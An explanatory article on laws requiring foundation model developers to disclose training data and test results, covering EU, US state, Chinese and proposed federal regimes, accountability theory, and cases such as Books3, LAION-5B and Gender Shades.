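# What Regulators Ask Foundation Model Developers to Disclose About Training and Testing, and Why

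## What is foundation model disclosure, and which laws ask for it?

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Foundation model disclosure means telling people outside the company what data went into the model, how much computing power its training took, how the company designed it, and how it performed in tests before release. For most of the technology's short history, companies decided how much to reveal. China began to require some of this information in 2023, the European Union in 2025 and California in 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

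A foundation model's developer is the company or body that trains and releases it. EU law calls the developer a "provider" and uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which means almost the same as "foundation model".

### How developers make a foundation model

Developers start by collecting data. They copy text, images and computer code from the public web with programs called crawlers, license archives from publishers, keep some of what their own users type, and pay people to write new material. They also use text produced by other AI models. They then remove much of this data, such as duplicates, spam and anything they judge harmful or useless.

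A model consists of many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In pretraining, software feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason. This is called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers, so people don't have to label it. Pretraining can use thousands of specialised chips for months. Engineers measure the total computation in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and several laws use that total to decide which developers have duties.

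A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it on example answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and reward it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. The model's conversational style, its refusals and much of its skill at long tasks come from this stage. "Ingredients" is a convenient word for everything that goes into making the model: training data, computing power, human labour, other models' outputs and design choices.

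Developers evaluate a model throughout post-training, before release, and after launch. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Others are red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model fail or do harm.

A developer usually releases a model either by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A firm that wants to sell a tool for summarising medical notes or screening job applicants can therefore rent or download a model instead of training one, then add instructions and perhaps some data. Such a firm is called a downstream developer, and a popular model can have many thousands of them. If the training data contained hardly any text in some dialect, every product built on the model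 may handle that dialect badly. The downstream developer will see the bad answers, but from the outside it will struggle to tell whether they are caused by the training data, the post-training or its own instructions.

### Audiences and documents

"Transparency" can mean disclosure to the public, to downstream developers or to a regulator, and each may learn quite different things about the same model. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers must record a model's training compute for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, but they don't have to publish it.

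These disclosure documents developed piecemeal. A datasheet describes who collected a dataset, how they collected it, what it contains and which uses it does not suit. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, modeled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, limits and test results. A system card describes the model together with the filters and other safeguards around it. In practice, companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, and a modern system card is often a very long account of safety testing. Unlike these documents, a transparency report comes out at regular intervals and covers a company's conduct as well as its product.

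In law, technical documentation is a file that a developer keeps for a regulator or for its business customers. EU law lists what the file must contain, and a voluntary Code of Practice provides a template, the Model Documentation Form. By contrast, the developer chooses which topics a model card covers, unless a law specifies them.

### From model cards to statutes

Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. Each card would run a page or two and break down a model's accuracy by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, so that a good average could not hide poor results for one group. The idea spread quickly. Developers in those years also tended to publish detailed research papers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the training datasets, their proportions in the training mix and the computing power used.

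OpenAI stopped publishing these details in March 2023, when it left the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method out of its technical report on GPT-4. It cited competition and safety as the reasons. Alongside the report, it published a system card of about sixty pages on the model's dangers and the company's attempts to reduce them. The laws that followed make a similar distinction between information about how a model is built and information about how it is tested.

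*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) proposed that developers report periodically against a common list of 100 indicators. The proposal was modelled on social media transparency reports. Google published the first of these in 2010, covering more than 1,200 government requests from 36 jurisdictions, and by 2021 some 88 technology companies had followed. The better reports put everything in one place, kept to a set structure and explained the context of their figures. But companies chose what to include, used formats that outsiders could not compare, and often failed to explain how they had calculated their figures. The proposal therefore requires someone other than the developer to write the list, standardise it and make developers explain their methods.

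The same history is a reason not to rely on goodwill. Bommasani and colleagues note that new voluntary reporting by the major platforms has fallen steeply since 2021, and that X stopped updating its transparency centre. They also found that government policies at the time were often imprecise about what developers had to disclose. By then, Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo had already introduced a first AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in Congress, and the EU was finishing its AI Act.

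### H.R. 8094, a disclosure law in miniature

Beyer tried again on 26 March 2026, this time with Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a fellow Democrat. Their *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which has the number H.R. 8094 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is not law. It is short, though, and it has nearly every part that a disclosure regime needs. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to write binding rules within a year of enactment. Those rules would have to cover eight items of information:

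1. A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the sources of training data and how the developer collected it, and whether and how the developer gathers and keeps data while people use the model.
2. The size and composition of the training data in broad terms, including languages and demographic information.
3. The developer's procedures for governing data.
4. The model's intended purposes, foreseen limitations and risks, past edits, version, release date and knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data stop), plus the developer's arrangements for monitoring and handling harmful incidents.
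5. The languages the model supports.
6. Efforts to align the model with the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a similar federally approved standard, or with a model specification, meaning a document that describes how a model ought to behave.
7. Results on public or industry-standard benchmarks, from the developer's own tests or an audit, and the precautions in place for risky questions. Twelve areas follow, among them medicine, weapons, elections, lending and hiring.
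8. The computing power used to train and operate the model.

The wording of the first item matches the EU's AI Act, which also requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content. In both cases, legislators left an agency to decide how much detail is sufficient. The bill's official title refers to information about "training data and algorithms", but none of the eight items covers a model's architecture, number of parameters or training method. The FTC could perhaps add these, since the list is a minimum, but it would not have to.

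Developers would send some of the information to the FTC and publish some of it on their own websites and on a central FTC site, in a machine-readable format. For most of the information, the FTC would decide whether it had to be published. A developer could redact material to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with another federal law, and would have to mark and justify each redaction. Trade secrets are not among those grounds. A company that builds its own covered model on top of another would link to the base model's disclosures and disclose only its own changes. This is a sensible way to handle layering, which makes foundation models hard to regulate.

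H.R. 8094 would cover any model that meets one of four tests. These are 10 million monthly users, 10 million monthly downloads, training compute above a set threshold, and strong performance, or the potential for it after easy modification, at tasks that could seriously endanger security, public health, civil rights or consumers. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*, a page on a site that tracks bills, gives only the first test when it describes the targets as models with more than 10 million monthly users. The performance test has no numerical threshold and could reach quite small models. A clause on updating the thresholds refers to a count of "monthly output instances" in the performance test, but that test contains no such count, so the reference is presumably left over from an earlier version.

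The largest uncertainty is that the bill exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data or code, and people commonly call these models open source too. The word "fully", together with the test that counts downloads, suggests that the sponsors meant the bill to cover at least some of them, but a developer could argue that its model is exempt. The EU's AI Act defines its exemption more carefully. It exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties if the model's licence and published information meet stated conditions and the model poses no systemic risk. These developers must still publish a summary of the training content.

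The FTC would enforce the bill under its existing powers, with no new penalties, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The rules would apply 90 days after the FTC issued them, so developers might have about fifteen months from enactment before any duty began. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that the industry group TechNet supports federal transparency rules in general. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought companies might be wary of rulemaking by the agency, which critics accuse of politicisation. *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Mental Health America among the bill's endorsers.

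The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter lists no later action. The bill will expire when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### The regimes compared

Outside Congress there is a good deal of actual law. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Who must disclose | Who receives the information |
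|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable | The public, downstream developers and the AI Office |
| California AB 2013 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians | The public |
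| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models with very high training compute; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor signed it in December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The public and a new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it in summer 2026 | Large AI developers | The public, independent auditors and the state |
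| China's filing system | In force since 15 August 2023 | Providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion | The Cyberspace Administration of China; the public sees a list of registered services |
| US Executive Order 14110 | President Biden issued it on 30 October 2023; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Developers of models with very high training compute | The federal government |

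These regimes differ in what they require. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation of their training data. The law looks weak as written since, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, it prescribes no specific enforcement mechanism or penalty. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws concern catastrophic risk and barely address training data. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the duties in those three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes beyond disclosure by requiring independent audits, according to NewsRadio 1000 KTOK's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). Of these regimes, only the EU's addresses all three audiences and covers both training data and testing.

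China requires a company to submit a security assessment and details of its service to the authorities before offering the service to the public. The public learns little beyond the fact of registration. Executive Order 14110 also required reports to officials rather than to the public. A new president can revoke an executive order, and this one was revoked on the next president's first day in office.

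Anyone with internet access can read the training summaries that companies publish to comply with EU law, or the safety frameworks they post to comply with California law, but filings with a regulator remain with that regulator. For an American outside the states in the table, the most useful mandatory disclosures about American models may well be those required by European law.

### Congress, the White House and the states

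The second federal disclosure bill of 2026 came from the Senate. On 24 September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford were introducing a bill that the FTC would enforce. A press release from Britt, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. The bill would require public disclosure about user data, safeguards and risks, according to *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026). On that description, it focuses more on safety and the treatment of users than H.R. 8094, which focuses more on training data.

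In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, posted on the website of the Office of Sen. Britt, the same four senators had called model and system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". Without a statute behind them, the cards fall somewhat short of that comparison. A food manufacturer must list sugar even if the figure is embarrassing, but a developer not covered by these laws can leave out whatever it likes.

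It is unclear whether the state laws will survive. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead*. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, but Congress can override one, and two drafts from 2026 would do that. A draft from Senate negotiators would displace state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, a bipartisan pair released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and in exchange states would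 lose the power to make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That phrase would probably cover SB 53 and its counterparts. Its effect on AB 2013 is less clear, since a duty to describe training data regulates publication but concerns development. Nobody has formally introduced the House draft, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

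California, New York and Illinois have partly prepared for a federal law. Developers there can meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed going well beyond disclosure, with baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut AI systems down, Rubio-Licht reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026).

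## Why do regulators want this information?

Legislators who back disclosure laws usually promise that disclosure will make AI developers accountable, but the word can mean many things. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and gave it a narrow meaning. He wanted to establish whether the European Union's institutions answered to anyone, but his definition also works well for AI companies.

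### What accountability requires

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They don't have to follow in every case, but Bovens argues that unless they are possible, the actor is only providing information.

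Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without anyone in particular examining it. When a company voluntarily publishes a model card, for example, readers have no right to ask follow-up questions. Bovens allows for informal obligations, though, so a company that felt bound to answer reporters' questions about its card would come closer to accountability.

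EU law adds most of the missing parts. The AI Office is the forum, in Bovens's terms, for providers' training summaries. It can check whether providers have filled in the official template correctly and demand corrections. The fine for non-compliance can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). However, the AI Office will not check whether a provider used any particular book or photograph. Copyright and data protection law still govern whether the provider collected its data lawfully, and the courts are the forum for disputes about copying.

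The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens recounts that in 1085 William I of England required property holders to declare what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. A training data summary is closer to that survey than to a parliamentary inquiry. The developer lists the data it has but doesn't need to justify having it, so any justification has to happen elsewhere.

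Bovens describes two further difficulties that also apply to AI. The first, the problem of many eyes, is that public bodies answer to several forums that want different information and judge by different standards. A copyright court and a safety regulator, for example, would ask a developer different questions about the same dataset. The second, the problem of many hands, is that so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who is responsible. Similarly, a downstream developer struggles to trace a bad answer to its cause.

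### The argument in four premises

The case for disclosure laws rests on a chain of claims that their supporters seldom write out in full:

1. Developers know things about their models that other people do not know and cannot easily find out.
2. Other people need that information to judge how the developers have behaved.
3. At least some of those people can act on their judgement.
4. Developers that expect to be judged will behave better.

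If all four are true, forcing developers to disclose should improve their conduct, but if any one is false, a law can make them produce a lot of documents without changing their conduct much.

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" for the gap in knowledge between developers and everyone else. The standard example is George Akerlof's market for used cars. The seller knows whether the car is a dud and the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer less for every car and owners of good ones tend to keep them. *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of American disclosure laws by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, discusses this example. It also describes moral hazard, which arises when one party cuts corners because the other can't watch what it does. A customer can't see how carefully a developer tested its model, so the developer has less reason to be careful.

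Some economists reply that the market will fix this without a law, because a firm with good news will announce it and customers will assume the worst about a firm that stays silent. Fung, Graham and Weil answer that markets often fail to supply the information people need, and that people often misread what they get. The economists' argument is also doubtful for training data in particular. Even a developer with a perfectly clean dataset would want to hide it from competitors, so customers can infer little from silence. And many of the people with a stake in the data, such as authors and photographers, can't put pressure on the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

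*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues, however, that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology, especially its risks, and that independent testers have to supply part of the evidence. A disclosure law can also make companies collect information they don't yet have. When Congress required American factories to report their total toxic emissions, they had to set up systems to measure and add them up, often for the first time.

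Outsiders need information about how a model was made mostly because holding a developer accountable means judging its conduct, which they can't do from the model's answers alone. A person who receives a false and damaging answer can't tell whether the developer knew about the fault before release, tested for it, or ignored a warning. Bommasani, Singer and their colleagues give several reasons for asking how developers obtain data. An exclusive licence may shut out competitors. The data may contain images of child abuse, or material that an attacker planted to corrupt the model. The data's owners may never have agreed to its use.

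The claim that other people can act on the information is the easiest to take for granted. Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argue in *Transparent to whom?* that no one can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine it. The California group would make most disclosures public because citizens, journalists and academics often notice a technology's harms first, and governments have limited staff to look for them.

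As for better behaviour, Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust beforehand. British and Dutch school inspectors put their reports online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers increasingly felt that they had to account for themselves in public. If AI companies respond in the same way, a disclosure could improve a company's behaviour even if few people read it, provided the company believes that somebody might.

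### What the regulators themselves say

The European Commission gives five purposes for the training summary and develops the one about copyright most fully. Rightsholders need to know what a model's training data contained to enforce their rights, and the Commission ties this to the fundamental rights to property and to an effective remedy. The Commission also hopes to help people whose personal data a developer has used. They may find it easier to exercise their rights under data protection law if one summary covers both what the developer scraped from the web and what it collected from its own users. The Commission adds that the summary doesn't replace the notices that law already requires.

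Downstream developers, a third group, may be able to judge how diverse the training data are. A firm building a product for Maltese speakers, for example, could test more heavily or choose another model if the data appeared to include little Maltese. Researchers could examine a model's limitations and the risks associated with its data. Finally, the Commission expects the summary to make markets more competitive. The summary must identify other AI models whose output a developer used for training, including through distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. Companies can then see whether someone has built a rival on their work. Users can also see whether a provider trains on what they type.

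These purposes are much more specific than "transparency", though the Commission qualifies most of them with "may". Some people can also act on the information more directly than others. A rightsholder who finds a match can go to court, while a researcher who publishes a paper about a worrying gap depends on a regulator or customer to read it.

The four US senators who compared model and system cards to nutrition labels in December 2025 were writing to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and Luka after reports that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves. According to the Office of Senator Katie Britt, they wanted better public reporting so that consumers, families, educators and policymakers could decide when it was appropriate to use a chatbot. They also wanted outside evaluators to be able to assess the risks, and asked the companies to commit to long-term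 research on how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing.

A nutrition label is short, has the same layout on every packet, and is visible to shoppers when they choose what to buy. A system card has none of these properties. An outside evaluator may learn a lot from two hundred pages of test results, but a parent deciding whether a twelve-year-old should have a chatbot probably won't read past the first few. Even a good label can fail. Fung, Graham and Weil imagine shoppers who read the label on a packet of biscuits and ignore it, who switch to a brand with less sugar and more saturated fat, or who buy the healthier brand and eat twice as many. Similarly, parents given a label for chatbots might pick the model with the best score for refusing dangerous requests, and then supervise their child's use of it less.

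California's reasoning depends much less on consumers. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice, which became the California report. The scholars began with a problem that an international panel of experts had called the "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early, on thin evidence, may write useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for good evidence, they may be too late to prevent the harm. The scholars proposed laws that would produce evidence through measures such as public disclosure, access for independent researchers and reports of harmful incidents. A government could use that evidence when it buys AI systems, writes new rules and decides which companies to investigate.

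The state legislature largely agreed. SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators that also describes the bill as very light-touch. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), opens with the legislature's reasons. The legislature found that the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced models, and it expected that further legislation might be needed as smaller developers caught up. It also stated that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, which disclosure alone doesn't guarantee. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes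 the law as a way to build the evidence base for future regulation.

On this view, disclosure can be worthwhile even if it changes no developer's behaviour, because the legislature can respond with a stricter law later. But this depends on somebody reading the evidence and being willing to legislate. SB 53 makes some provision for this. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of safety incidents, and the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions each year. Newsom proposed binding safety standards in November 2026, before either document was due, so the proposal could draw on what developers had published that year but not on the state's first summary of incidents.

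### Books3 and the pirate libraries

The best-known example of how the argument for disclosure works in practice concerns books. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI listed two collections called Books1 and Books2 without explaining what was in them. Later that year, an independent programmer, Shawn Presser, assembled a similar collection, Books3, so that people outside the big companies could train comparable models. It held about 196,000 books in plain text, copied from the pirate site Bibliotik. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included Books3 in a public dataset called the Pile and openly described its origin. In February 2023, Meta named Books3 in the paper on its first LLaMA model.

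A developer had voluntarily and publicly disclosed the source, but hardly any authors noticed, since few novelists read machine learning papers or would have recognised the source's name. In August 2023 the writer Alex Reisner, working for *The Atlantic*, extracted the book identification numbers from the files and matched more than 170,000 of them to titles. The magazine then published a tool that let authors search for their books by name.

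Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta in July 2023 and cited the LLaMA paper in their complaint. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The dates are too close for the lawsuit to explain the change, and OpenAI had already withheld details of its training data in March. Still, other companies would have noticed that the lawsuit relied partly on Meta's own disclosure of its source. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, because a voluntary system puts the most open companies at a disadvantage.

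The largest revelations came from court cases. Judges can order a company to hand over internal documents, and lawyers can question its staff under oath. In the case against Meta, a court unsealed filings in January 2025 that quoted an internal memo on Library Genesis (LibGen), a huge pirate library. According to the memo, Meta's AI team had approval to use it after "escalation to MZ", apparently a reference to Mark Zuckerberg.

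Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup wrote that the evidence showed Anthropic had downloaded Books3, at least five million copies of books from LibGen, and at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. He ruled that training a model on books was fair use under American copyright law, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement covered books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, but not Books3, which authors had been able to search for two years.

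These events support most of the argument for disclosure. The companies knew what they had copied, and authors needed that information to act. Once they had it, they recovered $1.5 billion. But it took a journalist and several lawsuits to bring out the facts. Authors also have to suspect copying before they sue, and most can't afford to sue on suspicion alone. EU law is meant to help with this problem, but the Commission's template doesn't ask for the titles of individual works, so a novelist who reads a summary may still not know whether her book was used.

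### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released the LAION-5B dataset in March 2022. It contained about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, and anyone could download it. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel could not look through them himself. He selected candidates using LAION's published scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. Specialised services then compared a digital fingerprint of each candidate with those of known abuse images. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

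LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which keep lists of known abuse material, and in August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report. Models already trained on the old version remained in circulation, and LAION could do nothing about copies of the old version on other people's computers.

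This is perhaps the clearest example of openness leading to a repair, and again no law required the disclosure. Thiel, a researcher, found the images because LAION had published the entire list. If LAION had published only a two-page description with its main sources and the total number of images, he would have had nothing to check. Nobody outside a company can run the same test on its private dataset, so outsiders don't know whether private datasets are cleaner. This is somewhat unfair to LAION, which took the blame for a problem that other developers may share.

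### Gender Shades

In the third case, the companies had not published accuracy figures by skin type. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by gender and skin type. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but their error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%. A customer who saw only a good average would have had no warning of this gap.

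Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the original study had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

| Company | First test, 2017 | Second test, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
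| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in 2018 had improved a lot within about a year, while the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates much like those of the original three before they were named. Public embarrassment seems to have worked. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed and could work on that. But drops of 18 to 30 percentage points are hard to explain as ordinary progress when two competitors were still doing so badly.

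Gender Shades supports the claim that companies behave better when they expect to be judged. It also weakens the claim that outsiders depend on developers for information, because Buolamwini and Gebru needed only access to the products and a well-made set of photographs. Their approach works for a program with one task and a right answer, but a general-purpose model has no short list of tasks to test, and testing its answers from outside can't establish where the training data came from. Gebru later helped propose model cards, which break down a model's performance by group.

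None of these three discoveries came from a law on AI disclosure, though hardly any such laws existed at the time. The discoveries do suggest that a disclosure law should help the people who do this sort of work, for instance by giving them information specific enough to check.

### Seeing, understanding and power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make the main objection to these arguments for disclosure in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that seeing inside a system doesn't guarantee that people will understand it, and understanding it doesn't guarantee that they can govern it, though advocates of transparency assume both. A system may be too complex even for the people who built it to understand. Modern language models are an extreme case. Even if a developer publishes all of a model's billions of parameters, an expert can't learn from reading them why the model gave a particular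 answer. A system may also change so often that a description is out of date by the time anyone reads it.

Ananny and Crawford are just as worried about power. If a company reveals something discreditable and nobody can make it stop, people may only learn that complaining is useless. Disclosure can also shift work onto individuals, who are expected to read the documents, understand them and protect themselves. And a company can hide an awkward fact by publishing so much other material that no one finds it. The California scholars discuss a related worry, "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. They propose making disclosures public, so that many kinds of people can use them, and planning beforehand how officials will analyse the information and act on it.

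The history of the datasets supports much of the objection, since almost nobody knew what the publicly available information contained. LAION's list was public for 21 months before Thiel reported the abuse images. Meta's paper named Books3 half a year before most authors had a practical way to learn what that meant for them.

Fung, Graham and Weil offer the most useful reply, and they largely accept that general openness achieves little. They point to the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Fifteen years after Congress passed it, businesses were making 82% of the requests, and individuals and public interest groups 1%. They recommend "targeted transparency" laws, which make organisations publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices to solve a particular problem. Such a law needs a specific purpose, a definite set of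 organisations that must disclose, a defined scope, a fixed format and place of publication, and enforcement.

The effect then depends on a cycle in which a company publishes information and people use it to make a choice they were going to make anyway. The company notices that their choices have changed and alters its product. Fung, Graham and Weil call information "embedded" when it has become part of how people decide. For that to happen, people must value the information and be able to understand it, and it must reach them at the right time and in a convenient form. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a letter grade for hygiene in the window, where diners see it before they sit down. American employers, by contrast, must give workers technical data sheets on dangerous chemicals. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and many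 could neither change jobs easily nor persuade a manager to use something safer.

Reisner's search tool let authors check whether their books were in Books3, a file that only programmers could use before. Fung, Graham and Weil found that intermediaries such as community groups and environmental campaigners often translate complicated data for people who have a decision to make. Legislators can't count on an intermediary doing this, but they can make the work easier by requiring machine-readable formats.

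A practical way to examine any item in a disclosure law is to identify who will use it and what decision it will change. A downstream developer choosing between two models already compares price and performance, and could easily also compare the languages in their training data. The owner of a large news site can look for its address in a training summary and decide whether to negotiate or sue, but an individual whose old blog posts went into the same model is less likely to find them listed. A parent is likely to find a system card hard to use, because it is more like the chemical data sheet than the letter grade.

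Targeted transparency works less well for foundation models than for restaurants. A restaurant's hygiene matters to the people who eat there, and they can go elsewhere. Many of the people with most at stake in a foundation model never chose it. They include authors whose books a company copied, children in training photographs, and job applicants rejected by somebody else's software. Because they aren't customers, they can't put pressure on a developer by switching to a competitor. Fung, Graham and Weil recognise that disclosure can also work through politics, as when residents campaign against a polluting factory. Disclosure is useful to people who aren't customers mainly if a court, a regulator or an organised group can act on it for them.

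Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen disclosure policies for *Full Disclosure* and concluded that such policies frequently fail or backfire, often because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. They do not promise that careful design will be enough to prevent this. They also found that disclosure laws need enforcement as much as any other regulation does, since a company will weigh the cost of honest reporting against the chance of getting caught.

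## What must developers say about their training data?

The EU has the most detailed public format for describing training data. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model there, open-source or not, must fill in the European Commission's template and publish the result. The template has sections on the model in general, the sources of its data, and how the developer processed that data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page word-processor file and reports finding only five completed ones by 12 January 2026.

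A developer must publish the summary by the day it puts the model on the EU market. If it trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly change the summary's contents. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps where they can't recover the information if they explain them. The summary covers every stage of training, including post-training, but not documents that a model retrieves while answering a question.

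### Size and general character

Developers tick one of three boxes to give the total amount of each type of data (text, images, audio and video). They count the data left after cleaning and filtering, just before training began. They measure text in tokens, the fragments that a model reads and predicts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) repeats a leaked account that put GPT-4's training data at about 10 trillion words, or 13 trillion tokens.

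The boxes for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle box spans a factor of 10,000. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion in 2023. Both would go in the middle box, as would a student project that used 2 billion. GPT-4 would go in the top box, and so would a model trained on ten times as much data as GPT-4. The middle boxes for other types of data are narrower, spanning a factor of 1,000 for images and 100 for audio and video.

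The developer also lists the kinds of content, such as fiction, press articles or computer code, and the month it last collected data. It describes the languages, with particular attention to the EU's official ones. It doesn't have to give proportions, so a developer could truthfully list all 24 official languages even if 95% of the text was in English. The Commission deliberately left out the exact mix because it regards that as a trade secret.

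### Public datasets

The Commission defines a public dataset as a ready-made collection from a third party that anyone can download for free. These datasets can include copyrighted material. The category includes snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying large parts of the web for years.

Developers must name and link to large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of their type that the developer used. For a developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. The developer must name a dataset of 2 trillion tokens but not one of 200 billion, which is about the length of 1.5 million novels at 130,000 tokens each.

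No more than 33 text datasets can each exceed 3% of the total, so the list is always short. A developer that used forty public datasets of equal size would list none of them, because each would make up only 2.5% of the total. The Commission does forbid developers from splitting a dataset to get below the threshold.

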